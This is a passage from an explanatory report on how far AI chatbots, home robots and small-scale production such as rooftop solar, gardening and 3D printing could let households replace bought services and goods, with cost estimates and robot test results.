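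Much of this use probably supplements tax software, which many people already use instead of an accountant. According to OpenAI figures in Government Technology (2026), tax questions to ChatGPT quadrupled in a year, and 30% of them were about filing forms and using tax software. Households that use AI this way still buy the software, which, according to *TaxCalcBench* (2025), contains a "tax engine" that calculates the return from the details the user enters.

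Relying on a chatbot alone to prepare a tax return is risky. The Washington Times (2026) describes a New York Times test in which four chatbots miscalculated the refund or tax owed on eight fictional returns by more than $2,000 on average. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* (2026) gives examples of AI tools denying a valid deduction for overtime pay and telling people to file in the wrong state. If a preparer charges $250, a $2,000 error would cancel eight years of savings. Optimists quoted in The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) expect fewer mistakes once a separate program checks the chatbot's return against the tax rules, much as AI already fixes errors in its own code.

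The share of taxpayers who would consider trusting AI over a tax professional fell to 37% in 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026). None of these sources measures whether tax preparers lost customers.

### Health, homework, repairs and software

Evidence on other services mostly measures how often people ask AI for help. In Google's American data, homework, personal health care, and repairs to appliances and vehicles all take up a much larger share of conversations than of people's time. A household might otherwise buy these services from a tutor, a clinic or a mechanic. But the data don't show whether someone skipped a doctor's appointment or went and wanted the diagnosis explained. Iscenko and colleagues also note that research on how AI affects learning has produced mixed results.

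AI can shorten the search for repair instructions, but not the repair itself. In an example from Blank, Schubert and Zhang, someone with a leaking tap might once have spent 20 to 30 minutes on plumbing forums and videos, while ChatGPT gives instructions in under two minutes. The person still has to buy the part and do the work. If that takes an hour, the whole job shrinks from about 85 minutes to 62, a much smaller percentage reduction than in the time spent finding instructions. The larger saving comes when good advice leads someone to attempt a repair they would otherwise have paid for. No study covered so far measures how often that happens.

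AI could replace paid software more fully than any other service, because writing a small program takes no physical work. A family could use AI to build a budgeting tool and cancel a subscription. In the browsing study, visits to the programming site GitHub were more common around ChatGPT sessions. This hints at such use, but the study does not show how many of those visitors were writing software for their own households.

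### Younger and richer households use AI more

The households that most need to cut their bills were the slowest to take up ChatGPT, according to the browsing data.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older head of household | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |

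Blank, Schubert and Zhang describe a widening divide, with the gap in ChatGPT use between high- and low-income households growing from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, so high-income households went from 1.7 to 1.5 times as likely to have used ChatGPT. Younger households stayed a little over twice as likely as older ones. The data leave out phones, so they may overstate the income gap if poorer households rely on phones more. The data also end in 2024, and use has spread widely since. By May 2026 the Gemini app alone had over 900 million monthly users worldwide.

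The age gap was still large in the 2026 tax season. In the survey that found 11% using or planning to use AI for tax help, the share was 23% among people aged 18 to 24 and 2% among those 55 and over. There may also be a gender gap. Women do more of the household work that AI might speed up, but Iscenko and colleagues cite research showing that women use AI less than men.

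## Can home robots take over physical housework, and at what cost?

A chatbot can explain how to do physical housework, but a person or a robot still has to do it. Several companies now sell robots for this work or take deposits for them. By late 2026 the best robots could fold towels, make beds and pick up toys in homes they had never entered, though they failed nearly half the time. The best-known robot on sale to households still relied heavily on people steering it remotely.

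### What a household can buy

NEO is a humanoid robot, meaning one with a roughly human shape, from the Californian company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists it at $20,000, or $499 a month on a subscription that ships later. Sacra's *1X Technologies* gives a six-month minimum for the subscription, so the cheapest way to try NEO costs about $3,000. 1X has started full production in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver to its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

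PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) describes the Isaac 1, a two-armed machine from Weave Robotics for sorting laundry, making beds and tidying rooms. Weave keeps the price lower by using wheels, which avoids the costly motors that legs need. The Isaac 1's predecessor, a stationary laundry folder that went on sale in February, has worked more than 2,000 hours for customers.

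Other robots are further from home use. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, reports that the two-legged robot Voxel still needs a major redesign, though its maker is already taking $200 deposits. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) notes that Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid and has indicated a consumer price, but Tesla has not confirmed when consumers can buy one.

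| Robot | Price | Planned delivery to homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | First US homes by the end of 2026, rentals later |
| Weave Isaac 1 | $7,999, or $449 a month | California from autumn 2026, more of the US through 2027 |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | 2028 or later |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000 to $30,000 (indicated) | No confirmed date |

1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. The owner can book a 1X "Expert" to guide the robot remotely through chores it does not know. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that these operators would do most tasks at launch, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing on its own. Little seems to have changed a year later. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*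 that operators in virtual-reality headsets still took over for almost anything complicated, such as getting water from the fridge or folding a jumper. The Russian magazine Computerra described NEO similarly in late October.

1X's launch announcement doesn't include a figure for how often remote operators step in. The frequency matters because when an operator folds a family's jumpers through a robot, the family is still paying for human labour, as it would with a visiting cleaner. Remote operation is also expensive. If an operator cost $20 an hour, 25 hours of their time would use up the $499 monthly fee. 1X uses the sessions to train its AI model, so the arrangement makes most sense as a temporary stage.

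### What robots do without help

In November 2025, Crowe wrote in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that he had yet to see a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. Ten months later, the American company Figure published the results of a much harder test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid, running a new AI model called Helix 2.5, without first collecting any data there.

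Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, describes a test in which a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, and make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. An attempt failed if the robot left a toy on the floor or a person had to intervene for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

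| Chore | Passed, Helix 2.5 | Passed, same system without the general training |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The 56% pass rate understates the robot's usefulness in one way, because picking up 12 toys out of 14 counts as a failure but would still help a parent. It overstates it in others. Figure had already trained the robot on these three chores in other places, with a separately adapted version of the model for each chore, so only the homes and objects were new. Rented homes may also be tidier than lived-in ones, as 爱范儿 points out, with no Lego in the carpet or charging cable down the side of the sofa.

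*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best assessment of a wider range of chores, though it predates Figure's test. It rated six household tasks by the best evidence for any robot.

| Task | Rating | What robots had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans and other harder items |
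| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | All the parts, in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Loading a dishwasher, wiping surfaces, but no robot did the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Carrying a bag, but not removing it from an indoor bin or closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Pouring, with spills and water on the leaves |
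| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single steps such as grilling meat that people had already cut |

Cooking is the largest part of home production by value and the furthest from automation. Even a robot that folded towels perfectly would leave households with most of the valuable work.

### Why homes are harder than factories

A factory can arrange its floor, lighting and parts around a robot, but homes are less predictable. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) points out that people move chairs, pets get in the way, and a cup may be in a different room each day. Rivière and Denain think this variability is the main obstacle for household robots. A home robot also needs to handle new items, such as a duvet, without being retrained.

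Handling objects also leaves less room for error than moving around them. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Better hands help. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip, but that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy that chores need.

Long chores multiply the chances of failure. If a robot has the same chance p of handling each item and must get all n of them right:

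chance of finishing the chore = pⁿ

Figure's robot cleared all 14 toys 40% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 94% on each toy. The same calculation gives about 89% for each of the four towels. At 94% per step, a robot would finish a 50-step job, such as cooking dinner and clearing up, less than 5% of the time. At 99% it would finish about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. These estimates, which multiply the success rates of the steps, are too low for a robot that notices a mistake and tries again, as Helix 2.5 sometimes does, and too high for cooking, where a burnt sauce cannot be retried.

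Home robots also pose a safety risk, because a heavy one could injure a child if it fell. 1X's NEO has a soft body and weighs 30 kilograms, less than half as much as the standard H2 humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree. Another Chinese company, Qiyuan, has started with a companion robot that is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms. Small size makes a robot safer, but it also limits which chores it could do.

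### How companies train them

Most current systems learn by imitation. A company first trains a large general model on many kinds of behaviour, then adapts it with a smaller set of examples for a particular chore. Getting enough examples is difficult because nobody has a record of human movement comparable to the internet text used to train language models.

Companies can collect examples by having operators steer a robot through a chore with headsets and gloves. This produces exactly the right kind of data but takes a worker and a robot for every hour recorded. For *RDT2*, a robot model presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, people recorded more than 10,000 hours with a hand-held device instead of a robot. Robots can also practice movement in simulation. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained one layer of its previous system in more than 200,000 simulated environments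 at once.

Ordinary video of people is the cheapest data to collect in bulk. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to help build a data set. Figure also pays people to upload videos through an app. According to 爱范儿, the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries by late August 2026 and had collected over 16 million videos, for which Figure had paid $15 million.

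The variety of homes in the training data seems to matter a great deal. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model with parts of that data removed. In unfamiliar conditions, the model followed instructions 94% of the time with all the data, but only 33% without the data from stationary robots in many other homes. Figure's comparison supports the same conclusion, since general training raised the pass rate from 8% to 56% with everything else unchanged.

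The main disagreement about how soon home robots will be useful is whether more data can raise 56% to something like 95%. Figure trained four models, doubling the data each time up to eight times the original amount, and found that errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, points out that the experiment varied only the amount of data, not model size. The experiment also measured predictions rather than finished chores, and a small fall in prediction error could mean a large gain in beds made or hardly any. Figure plans to spend more than $1 billion in a year on data and computing, which should settle the question.

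### The cost of a useful hour

A rented robot costs the same however much it does, so its cost per hour depends on its utilisation, the share of the available hours in which it does useful work:

cost per useful hour = monthly cost ÷ useful hours a month

A robot that costs $499 a month and works 10 hours a month costs about $50 an hour. But Rivière and Denain estimate that household robots take two to ten times as long as people to do the same work. The last column below uses a figure of four times.

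| Useful robot hours a month | Cost per robot hour | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $200 |
| 40 | $12.50 | $50 |
| 300 | $1.70 | $6.70 |

The 300 hours in the last row amount to ten hours a day. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) gives NEO's battery life as four hours, so the robot would have to recharge at least twice a day. That schedule is possible if the robot works while the family is asleep or out.

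Most families have enough housework to keep a home robot busy. Two average American adults spend about 120 hours a month on cooking, cleaning, gardening, repairs and household paperwork. A robot that did half of that at a quarter of human speed would work 240 hours a month. If it cost $500 a month, each hour of human work it replaced would cost about $8.30. So far, robots can't do enough different chores to be used that much. Suppose a robot could only fold laundry, tidy and make beds, which take a family 10 hours a month. The robot would need 40 hours, and the family would pay $50 for each hour of work it avoided. If the robot also failed 44% of the time and somebody had to redo the work, the cost would rise to about $89, which is usually more than a human cleaner would cost.

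Buying is cheaper than renting if the robot lasts. Spread over five years, NEO costs $333 a month and Isaac 1 costs $133, before electricity, repairs and any interest. For the same 10 hours of housework, an Isaac 1 would cost its owner about $13 an hour, roughly the wage the Bureau of Economic Analysis used for household workers in 2020. That would be a good result for a first-generation robot, but only if it does the chores unaided and lasts five years, and no owner has had one long enough to know whether it will.

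Making a household's own robot faster hardly changes these figures. The family still has 10 hours of chores and the same monthly cost, so it gains only if the robot also learns to do other chores. Someone who hires robots out gains directly from speed, because a faster robot can serve more customers.

### Sharing a robot instead of owning one

A business that kept the same $499-a-month robot busy for 160 hours a month would pay about $3.10 an hour for it. At that rate, the 40 hours a family needed would cost $125, compared with $499 for a robot of its own that stood idle most of the month. Hiring the business would be cheaper for the family as long as transport, staff and profit added less than $374.

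One such service, Gatsby in San Francisco, has sent humanoids made by other firms to clean apartments since May 2026, at $150 a visit. Three visits a month would cost $450, a little less than NEO's rent, and two would cost almost $200 less than the rent. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) describes another service that charges €26 an hour and has a waiting list. Hart puts Gatsby's price at the low end of what human cleaners charge, which suggests that new firms with few robots, and probably staff to move and watch them, have not yet passed on much of a saving.

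Many households could share one laundry-folding robot. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA that folds about 40 shirts an hour. Running 20 hours a day, it would fold 800, enough for 200 families of four that each wear four shirts a day. Even if the robot cost ten times NEO's rent, each family's share would be about $25 a month, plus washing and delivery. DYNA's robots already fold towels commercially. They folded more than 200,000 in three months for 10 business clients, and 99% passed inspection. Households once sent their washing to steam laundries and brought it back home when they bought their own machines, and with robots they might send the folding out again.

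Sharing a robot between households works badly for small, frequent jobs. If a robot travels for 40 minutes to spend 20 minutes clearing up after dinner, it spends two-thirds of its time travelling. A household that owns a robot can also have the work done overnight, without booking. A robot shared within an apartment building would avoid most of the travel and could be busy all day. Detached houses would have less to gain from sharing.

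As robots learn more chores and households use them for more hours, sharing a robot saves fewer dollars per hour. A household that used its own robot for 300 hours a month would pay $1.70 an hour, and a business that ran an identical one for 600 hours would pay about $0.80. Few families with an income would give up their own robot to save 90 cents an hour.

### How much housework might robots do in the future?

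Experts are fairly cautious. In *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated within ten years. On average they expected 39%, with estimates ranging from 59% for grocery shopping to 21% for physical childcare. Japanese men were notably more pessimistic than the other experts.

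39% of the average American's 3.17 hours a day of home production is about 1.2 hours, or 75 hours a month for a couple. Some of that work doesn't need a robot, since a household can already automate much of its grocery shopping by ordering online for delivery. The experts also gave their answers before Figure's test and before most of the robots in this section existed, so some would probably answer differently now.

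Adam Dorr of the think tank RethinkX expects far more. *Living Like Kings* (Dorr 2025) predicts that by 2040 anyone who owns or rents a humanoid will have a chef, electrician, carpenter, therapist and tutor in one machine, and that more people will have robots than have cars today. Dorr argues that robots' skills are software, so once one robot can wire a house, its maker can copy the skill to every other robot, whereas each human electrician needs years of training. He also expects robots to work through the night at almost no extra cost.

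The copying argument is strong. Figure used the same trained model for each chore in all 30 homes, and it could install a better one on every robot it has built. But Dorr gives no evidence that robots will acquire expert skills by the mid-2030s, as he expects. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated assembling IKEA furniture as early research, because the best robot could position one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Dorr's claim about cost applies to each extra hour of work, not to the price of the robot or the wire and timber it uses.

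Hart cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the market for humanoids will be worth $38 billion in 2035, which is hard to reconcile with Dorr's timetable. At $20,000 each, that would be at most 1.9 million robots a year, many of them for factories and warehouses. Sales would then have to grow enormously in five years for robots to outnumber today's cars. Rivière and Denain describe a nearer milestone, a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. They think it would open up a large consumer market even at about $20,000.

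Dorr expects robots to reach people who can afford a car first, then people who can afford a smartphone, and finally everyone. Isaac 1 already costs about as much as a used car. For someone living on $100 a week, or about $433 a month, renting Isaac 1 or NEO would cost more than their income. A $500 robot that lasted five years would cost them about $8 a month, but NEO's price would have to fall by 97.5% to reach $500.

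## Can a household make its own energy, food and goods as cheaply as industry?

Even a free robot would need electricity, ingredients and materials. These are most of the inputs a household buys, so families could live without cash only if they could produce them too. Industry's advantage comes from economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as one plant produces more. Robots would weaken some causes of that fall but not others.

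### Why a large plant costs less per unit

Industry has a cost advantage partly because larger equipment needs less material for each unit of capacity. A cubic tank with sides one metre long holds one cubic metre and needs six square metres of steel. A tank with sides twice as long holds eight times as much and needs four times the steel. Chemical Engineering's *Why big always wins* uses a folded paper cup to show that the cost of material rises with volume to the power of two-thirds, as it commonly does for tanks and pipes. Large furnaces also save fuel because they have less surface through which heat can escape for each tonne inside.

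Engineers apply the same idea to whole plants:

cost of plant 2 ÷ cost of plant 1 = (capacity of plant 2 ÷ capacity of plant 1)^E

Process Engineering's *Cost/capacity relationships from first principles* (2000) puts the exponent E at 0.6 to 0.75 in most cases. With E at 0.6, engineers call it the six-tenths rule. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and can make a million tonnes a year, which is $1,000 per tonne of yearly capacity. For a plant one-thousandth the size:

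cost = $1 billion × (1/1,000)^0.6 ≈ $16 million

cost per tonne of yearly capacity = $16 million ÷ 1,000 ≈ $16,000

The small plant costs about 16 times as much per unit of capacity, but equipment is only part of the product's cost. If equipment accounts for 20% of the large plant's cost per tonne and nothing else changes, the small plant's product costs about four times as much.

The exponent varies between industries. *Plant size*, a study of grain ethanol plants, estimates 0.836, which would shrink the 16-fold penalty to about three. It also reports some signs that unit costs rise again in very large plants. *Theory and evidence for using the economy-of-scale law in power plant economics* reports that most engineering studies found exponents of 0.7 to 0.9 for coal power stations and 0.4 to 0.6 for nuclear ones. It also reports that the law holds only over a limited range of sizes. A family's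 needs are often a million times smaller than one plant's output, far outside that range. At that size there may be no working version of the plant, or the family may use quite different equipment.

Labour and design also cost less per unit at larger scale. One operator can watch a large reactor as easily as a small one. A company that spends $1 million designing a product adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit if it sells ten million, and $1,000 if it sells a thousand.

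Big producers also usually pay less for materials, since they can bargain harder and take delivery by the truckload. They keep their machines busy, which matters as much for ovens and lathes as for home robots. And they need proportionally fewer spares because, as isidore.co's *Economies of scale* explains, machines rarely all break down at once. Twenty machines might share two spare motors, while a household with one machine needs its own spare or has to wait for a new one.

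A large plant also has to reach its customers, so it makes sense only if the savings in production exceed the cost of the pipes, wires or lorries. *The bigger the better*, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, sets out this condition for power and sewage networks. Transport costs matter most for heavy, bulky products. The CMI Group, writing about factory-built housing, quotes Brian Potter's observation that buildings weigh far more per dollar of value than cars or electronics. That limits how far a factory can ship them, and so how large it can grow.

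### What robots change

| Source of industry's advantage | Effect of cheap robots and AI |
|---|---|
| Labour spread over more units | Mostly disappears |
| Design spread over more units | Mostly disappears, since AI can design and anyone can copy a file |
| Bulk buying | Shrinks a little, as handling small orders gets cheaper |
| Utilisation | Shrinks for general-purpose robots, stays for specialised machines |
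| Geometry and heat loss | Stays |
| Purity | Mostly stays |

High purity is cheaper to achieve at large scale because separating a substance from its contaminants takes many stages of equipment, and because testing a batch costs about the same whether it holds one dose of a medicine or 100,000. A robot can run the test, but it still needs instruments and reference samples.

Factories would get robots too. Suppose a factory makes an item for $5, of which $2 is labour, and delivery and retail add $4. A household could make the same item with $6 of materials, energy and equipment and an hour of work. If robots did all the factory and household work for free, the factory's cost would fall to $3. If delivery and retail still added $4, the shop price would be $7, and making the item at home would save a dollar. But much of the cost of delivery and retail is also labour. If robots halved that cost,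 the shop price would be $5, and buying would be cheaper. Whether home production is cheaper therefore depends on how much robots reduce the cost of delivery and retail.

Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) argue in *Small Modular Infrastructure* that automation is reversing "bigger is better" in industries such as power generation, transport and the processing of raw materials. A company can save money by building one unit a thousand times larger, or by building a thousand identical small units and improving with each one. They find that the second method generally saves as much capital cost as the first. Under the six-tenths rule, each doubling in size cuts the cost per unit of capacity by 24%. Small units would match that if their cost fell by 24% each time their maker doubled the number built. Large plants often need their size to spread operators' wages over more output, so cheap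 automation removes one reason to build them.

Electricity provides some evidence that small, mass-produced units can compete with large plants. Engineering studies found the strongest economies of scale in nuclear power, yet Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), a yearly comparison by an investment bank, puts new American nuclear power at 17.5 to 25.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Solar farms, which consist of hundreds of thousands of identical panels, produce at 4 to 9.8 cents. Mass production does not guarantee low costs, however. Lazard's rough estimate for small modular reactors is about 21 cents, no better than for large ones, but companies have yet to build them in numbers. Nettler's *Building Small is the Next Big Thing* (2012) lists chlorine plants, biomass systems and data centres among other examples of the shift to small, mass-produced units.

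Small units compete best with large ones when the process happens on a surface. A solar panel collects light over its area, and a battery or an electrolysis cell reacts along its plates, so a unit ten times as large needs about ten times as much material. Salt-water swimming pools already make their own chlorine by electrolysis. Furnaces and chemical reactors work throughout a volume, so small ones are at a disadvantage because they have more wall for each litre they hold.

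Small units need not be in people's homes, though. A company can put them all in one place or spread them out, as Business Xpansion Journal's *In Many Industries, Economies of Size Is Shifting to Economies of Numbers* notes in summarising the study. The argument shows that a household could own an efficient machine, but not that the household would run it more cheaply than a firm with a thousand of them.

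### Electricity from the roof

Solar power is the best test, since the same panels go on roofs and in fields. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), from the American solar industry's trade association, gives average prices for the second quarter of 2026. Panels cost $0.37 per watt for homes and businesses and $0.33 for solar farms. A complete home system cost $3.36 per watt, compared with $0.95 for a solar farm with fixed panels. Everything except the panels cost a household about $3 per watt, nearly five times the solar farm's $0.62.

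The table converts prices into a rough cost per kWh, excluding upkeep, for panels that yield 1,300 kWh per kilowatt each year for 25 years. At 6% interest, the yearly payment on a 25-year loan is 7.8% of the price.

| System | Price per watt | Cost per kWh, no interest | Cost per kWh, 6% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US home, average | $3.36 | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| US home, quotes from late 2025 | $2.49 | 8 cents | 15 cents |
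| Australian home | $0.82 | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| US solar farm, fixed panels | $0.95 | 3 cents | 6 cents |

The lower American price comes from EnergySage, a website where installers compete for customers. The Australian price is from Boston University (2025), which put the American price at $2.53 at the time. At that price, an Australian family pays less per watt than an American solar farm does. Some of the difference may be subsidy, because Australian installers usually deduct a government incentive before quoting. Paperwork also contributes. The solar entrepreneur Andrew Birch, quoted by pv magazine, says that an Australian installer can sell a system on Tuesday and fit it on Wednesday, while an American permit can take two to six months. Estimates of the gap differ a good deal. The campaign group Permit Power puts a 7-kilowatt system at $28,000 in the United States, $10,000 in Germany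 and $4,000 in Australia, according to pv magazine's *Cutting solar permit delays could add 20 million US rooftop systems* (2025). On any of these figures, most of the extra cost of small systems in the United States comes from selling, permitting and installing, and little comes from geometry or the panels.

A household also compares the cost of rooftop solar with the price of delivered power, which is much higher than a solar farm's cost. ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026* gives the US government's forecast of 18 cents per kWh for the average home in 2026, and about 30 cents in New England. Power from the average American roof costs 10 cents per kWh without interest, well below the national average price, but 20 cents for a family that borrows at 6%, which is above it. Families who cannot pay cash may do worse than the table suggests, because lenders' fees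 raise the price of the system. In 2024 the median home system cost $3.50 per watt in cash and $4.70 with a loan, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025).

There is disagreement over how much of the grid's cost rooftop solar avoids. Power that a house uses as it is generated needs no grid wires, and pv magazine's *Lazard says fossil fuel costs double that of utility-scale solar* (2024) points out that rooftop solar can reduce the need for long-distance lines, a benefit that cost comparisons like Lazard's omit. But a family that buys no power at noon still needs the local wires in the evening. The utility has to recover nearly the same cost from fewer sales, so it raises its rates or fixed charges, and the solar family's neighbours pay for part of its saving. After California changed its rules on paying homes for surplus power, households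 there responded by buying batteries, and the share of new home solar systems that included one rose from 14% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

The household's disadvantage is largest in batteries. Home batteries averaged $1,074 per kWh of storage in EnergySage's quotes. Dardour and Zamora (2026), in the International Renewable Energy Agency's cost survey, put large batteries at about $140 per kWh in 2025, though that figure is worldwide. If a battery lasts 15 years and charges once a day, storage adds 20 cents to each kWh at the home price and less than 3 cents at the large-scale price. Evening power from an American home's own system would therefore cost around 30 cents per kWh even without interest, well above the average grid price. Lazard puts power from solar farms with batteries at 6.1 to 15.6 cents per kWh before delivery.

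Leaving the grid would cost far more. The US government's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (EIA, 2026) forecasts that the average home in the Pacific states will use 660 kWh a month in summer, or about 22 kWh a day. The typical home battery holds 13.5 kWh, enough for about 15 hours. Storing three days' supply would cost roughly $70,000 at EnergySage's price. A grid needs much less storage per home because clouds rarely cover a whole region at once and other power stations can make up the shortfall.

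Robots could cut the cost of installing solar panels, and a family that puts them on its own roof needs no extra land. The typical system covers only about a quarter of the roof. But 92% of the home systems installed in 2024 went on detached houses, so most people in flats do not have this advantage. For a homeowner with some savings, daytime electricity is probably the strongest case for home production, though grid power is still cheaper at night and in winter.

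### Food from the garden

Staple foods are so cheap that a household saves little by growing them. The Russian families with plots earned about 9 cents an hour by growing potatoes and cabbage, and Borsodi bought all his wheat. An acre of American wheat typically yields around 50 bushels, or 1,360 kilograms, enough calories for about six people for a year. At $6 a bushel, the crop is worth $300. The farm spends only a few hours of labour on that acre, because one combine harvester, costing several hundred thousand dollars, can cover a hundred acres in a day. A robot that did all the work on a family's own acre would therefore save only those few hours compared with the farm.

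Growing vegetables at home saves more money than growing grain. Suppose a family plants a bed of 20 square metres and harvests 80 kilograms of tomatoes, beans and salad that would have cost $4 a kilogram in a shop. After spending $80 on seeds, compost and water, it saves $240. If the work takes 80 hours, the family saves $3 for each hour of work, which is poor pay for someone with a job but better than nothing for someone without one. The same bed planted with wheat would yield less than 7 kilograms of grain, which a farmer would sell for about $1.50.

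That vegetable bed saves money because fresh produce is heavy with water, spoils quickly and costs a lot to move and sell. American farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food, so Borsodi was right that most of the price is added after the harvest. But much of the rest pays for milling, cooking, packing and restaurant service, which a household has to replace with its own labor and equipment. Even without land, a family could save some of the difference by buying flour or dried beans in large sacks.

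The 80 kilograms of vegetables would also provide too little food for the family. At roughly 250 calories per kilogram, they would feed one adult for ten days. Robots could weed and water a much larger garden and raise yields by tending each plant separately, but they could not provide more land. In most suburbs, the acre or more that a family would need to feed itself costs more than the food it could produce.

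Growing staples indoors would save land but use an enormous amount of electricity. A kilogram of flour contains about 4 kWh of food energy. If wheat under lamps turned 3% of the electricity into food energy, growing that kilogram would take about 130 kWh, or $24 at the average household electricity price. Even at 4 cents per kWh, the lowest price for solar farm power, the electricity would cost over $5. Flour sells for around a dollar or two a kilogram because wheat grows in free sunlight. Herbs and lettuce make more sense indoors, since people pay for their freshness rather than their calories.

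### Printing household goods

The best advocates of small-scale fabrication are researchers who study cheap 3D printers, which build objects from melted plastic. In *Emergence of Home Manufacturing in the Developed World*, Petersen and Pearce (2017) printed 26 objects from free designs, including a shower head, a lens hood and a spoon holder. They compared the cost of the plastic and electricity with the lowest and highest prices they found for similar products.

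| | At the lowest shop prices | At the highest shop prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all 26 objects | $279 | $1,376 |
| Cost of plastic and electricity | $19 | $19 |
| Saving | 93% | 99% |
| Gain over five years, after buying the printer | $1,349 | $12,324 |

The five-year figures imply a printer costing about $1,250 and 52 prints a year, enough to make the full set of 26 objects twice a year. They exclude labour and failed prints. Using the highest prices also inflates the upper estimate, because 31% of those savings come from one item, a torque wrench nozzle that one seller listed at $419.58. The lower estimate is more believable, at $270 a year after the cost of the printer. If each print took 15 minutes of attention, the family would save about $21 per hour of work. Decent printers now sell for a few hundred dollars, which would raise the yearly gain to around $460.

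The harder assumption to accept is that a family wants 52 small plastic objects a year that it would otherwise have bought for about $11 each. Three of the four most downloaded designs were a Pokémon planter, a figurine based on Rodin's work and a model of the Death Star. Even if a family did want that many, $460 is under 1% of what the working couples in the retirement studies spent in a year.

3D printing at home saves the most when an item's shop price reflects scarcity rather than production cost. A replacement foot for a sewing machine took 4 cents of plastic and electricity to print, but cost at least $5.99 to buy. The cheapest phone case cost 99 cents in a shop and 47 cents to print, so the family would save 52 cents for 100 minutes of printing.

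Factories usually make plastic parts by injecting melted plastic into a steel mould, which takes less than a minute per part. If the mould costs $20,000 and the plastic for each part costs 5 cents, each part costs 7 cents in a run of a million but just over $20 in a run of a thousand. 3D printers need no mould, so the first copy costs the same as the thousandth, and a household can change the design to fit its own shelf or hand at no extra cost. AI that turned a spoken description into a printable file would strengthen this advantage, because most people cannot make such a file themselves.

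### Sharing a workshop

Petersen and Pearce's printer would run for about 200 hours a year, or 2% of the time. Spread over five years, its price adds $4.81 to an object that uses 72 cents of plastic and electricity. If ten families shared the printer, it would add 48 cents, and the object would cost $1.20 in all. Printing at that price would cost less than the factory's $20,000 mould for any part with fewer than about 17,000 buyers.

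Sharing saves much more on expensive machines. A $20,000 cutting machine that lasts five years would cost one family $4,000 a year. If 100 families shared it, each would pay $40 a year, plus a share of the rent, repairs and someone to look after it. These savings support Schor's case for the New Work centres, and a robot could run the workshop overnight.

Laplume, Anzalone and Pearce (2015) similarly conclude, in *Open-source, self-replicating 3-D printer factory for small-business manufacturing*, that individual owners must serve other people to keep a printer busy enough to earn an unusually high return. That would make them small businesses rather than home producers.

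The argument for sharing machines favours small workshops only up to a point. If 100 families can share a machine more cheaply than one family can own it, 100,000 families could share a bigger machine more cheaply still, and the result is a factory. A workshop is the better choice only where a custom fit, a short wait or savings on transport outweigh the factory's lower costs. This is more often true of repairs, spare parts and bulky furniture than of cups, clothes or toys. Timber shelves, for instance, are expensive to ship assembled, and a workshop can cut them to fit an odd corner.

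### Steel, plastics, fertiliser and chips

All of this fabrication starts with bought materials. The plastic in Petersen and Pearce's tests cost the household around $24 a kilogram, while factories buy ordinary plastic pellets for a dollar or two. Families could narrow the gap by melting down their own waste, but somebody still has to make the plastic first. Plastic production relies on plants that heat oil or gas to over 800°C. These can produce a million tonnes or more a year, and their size considerably lowers the cost per tonne.

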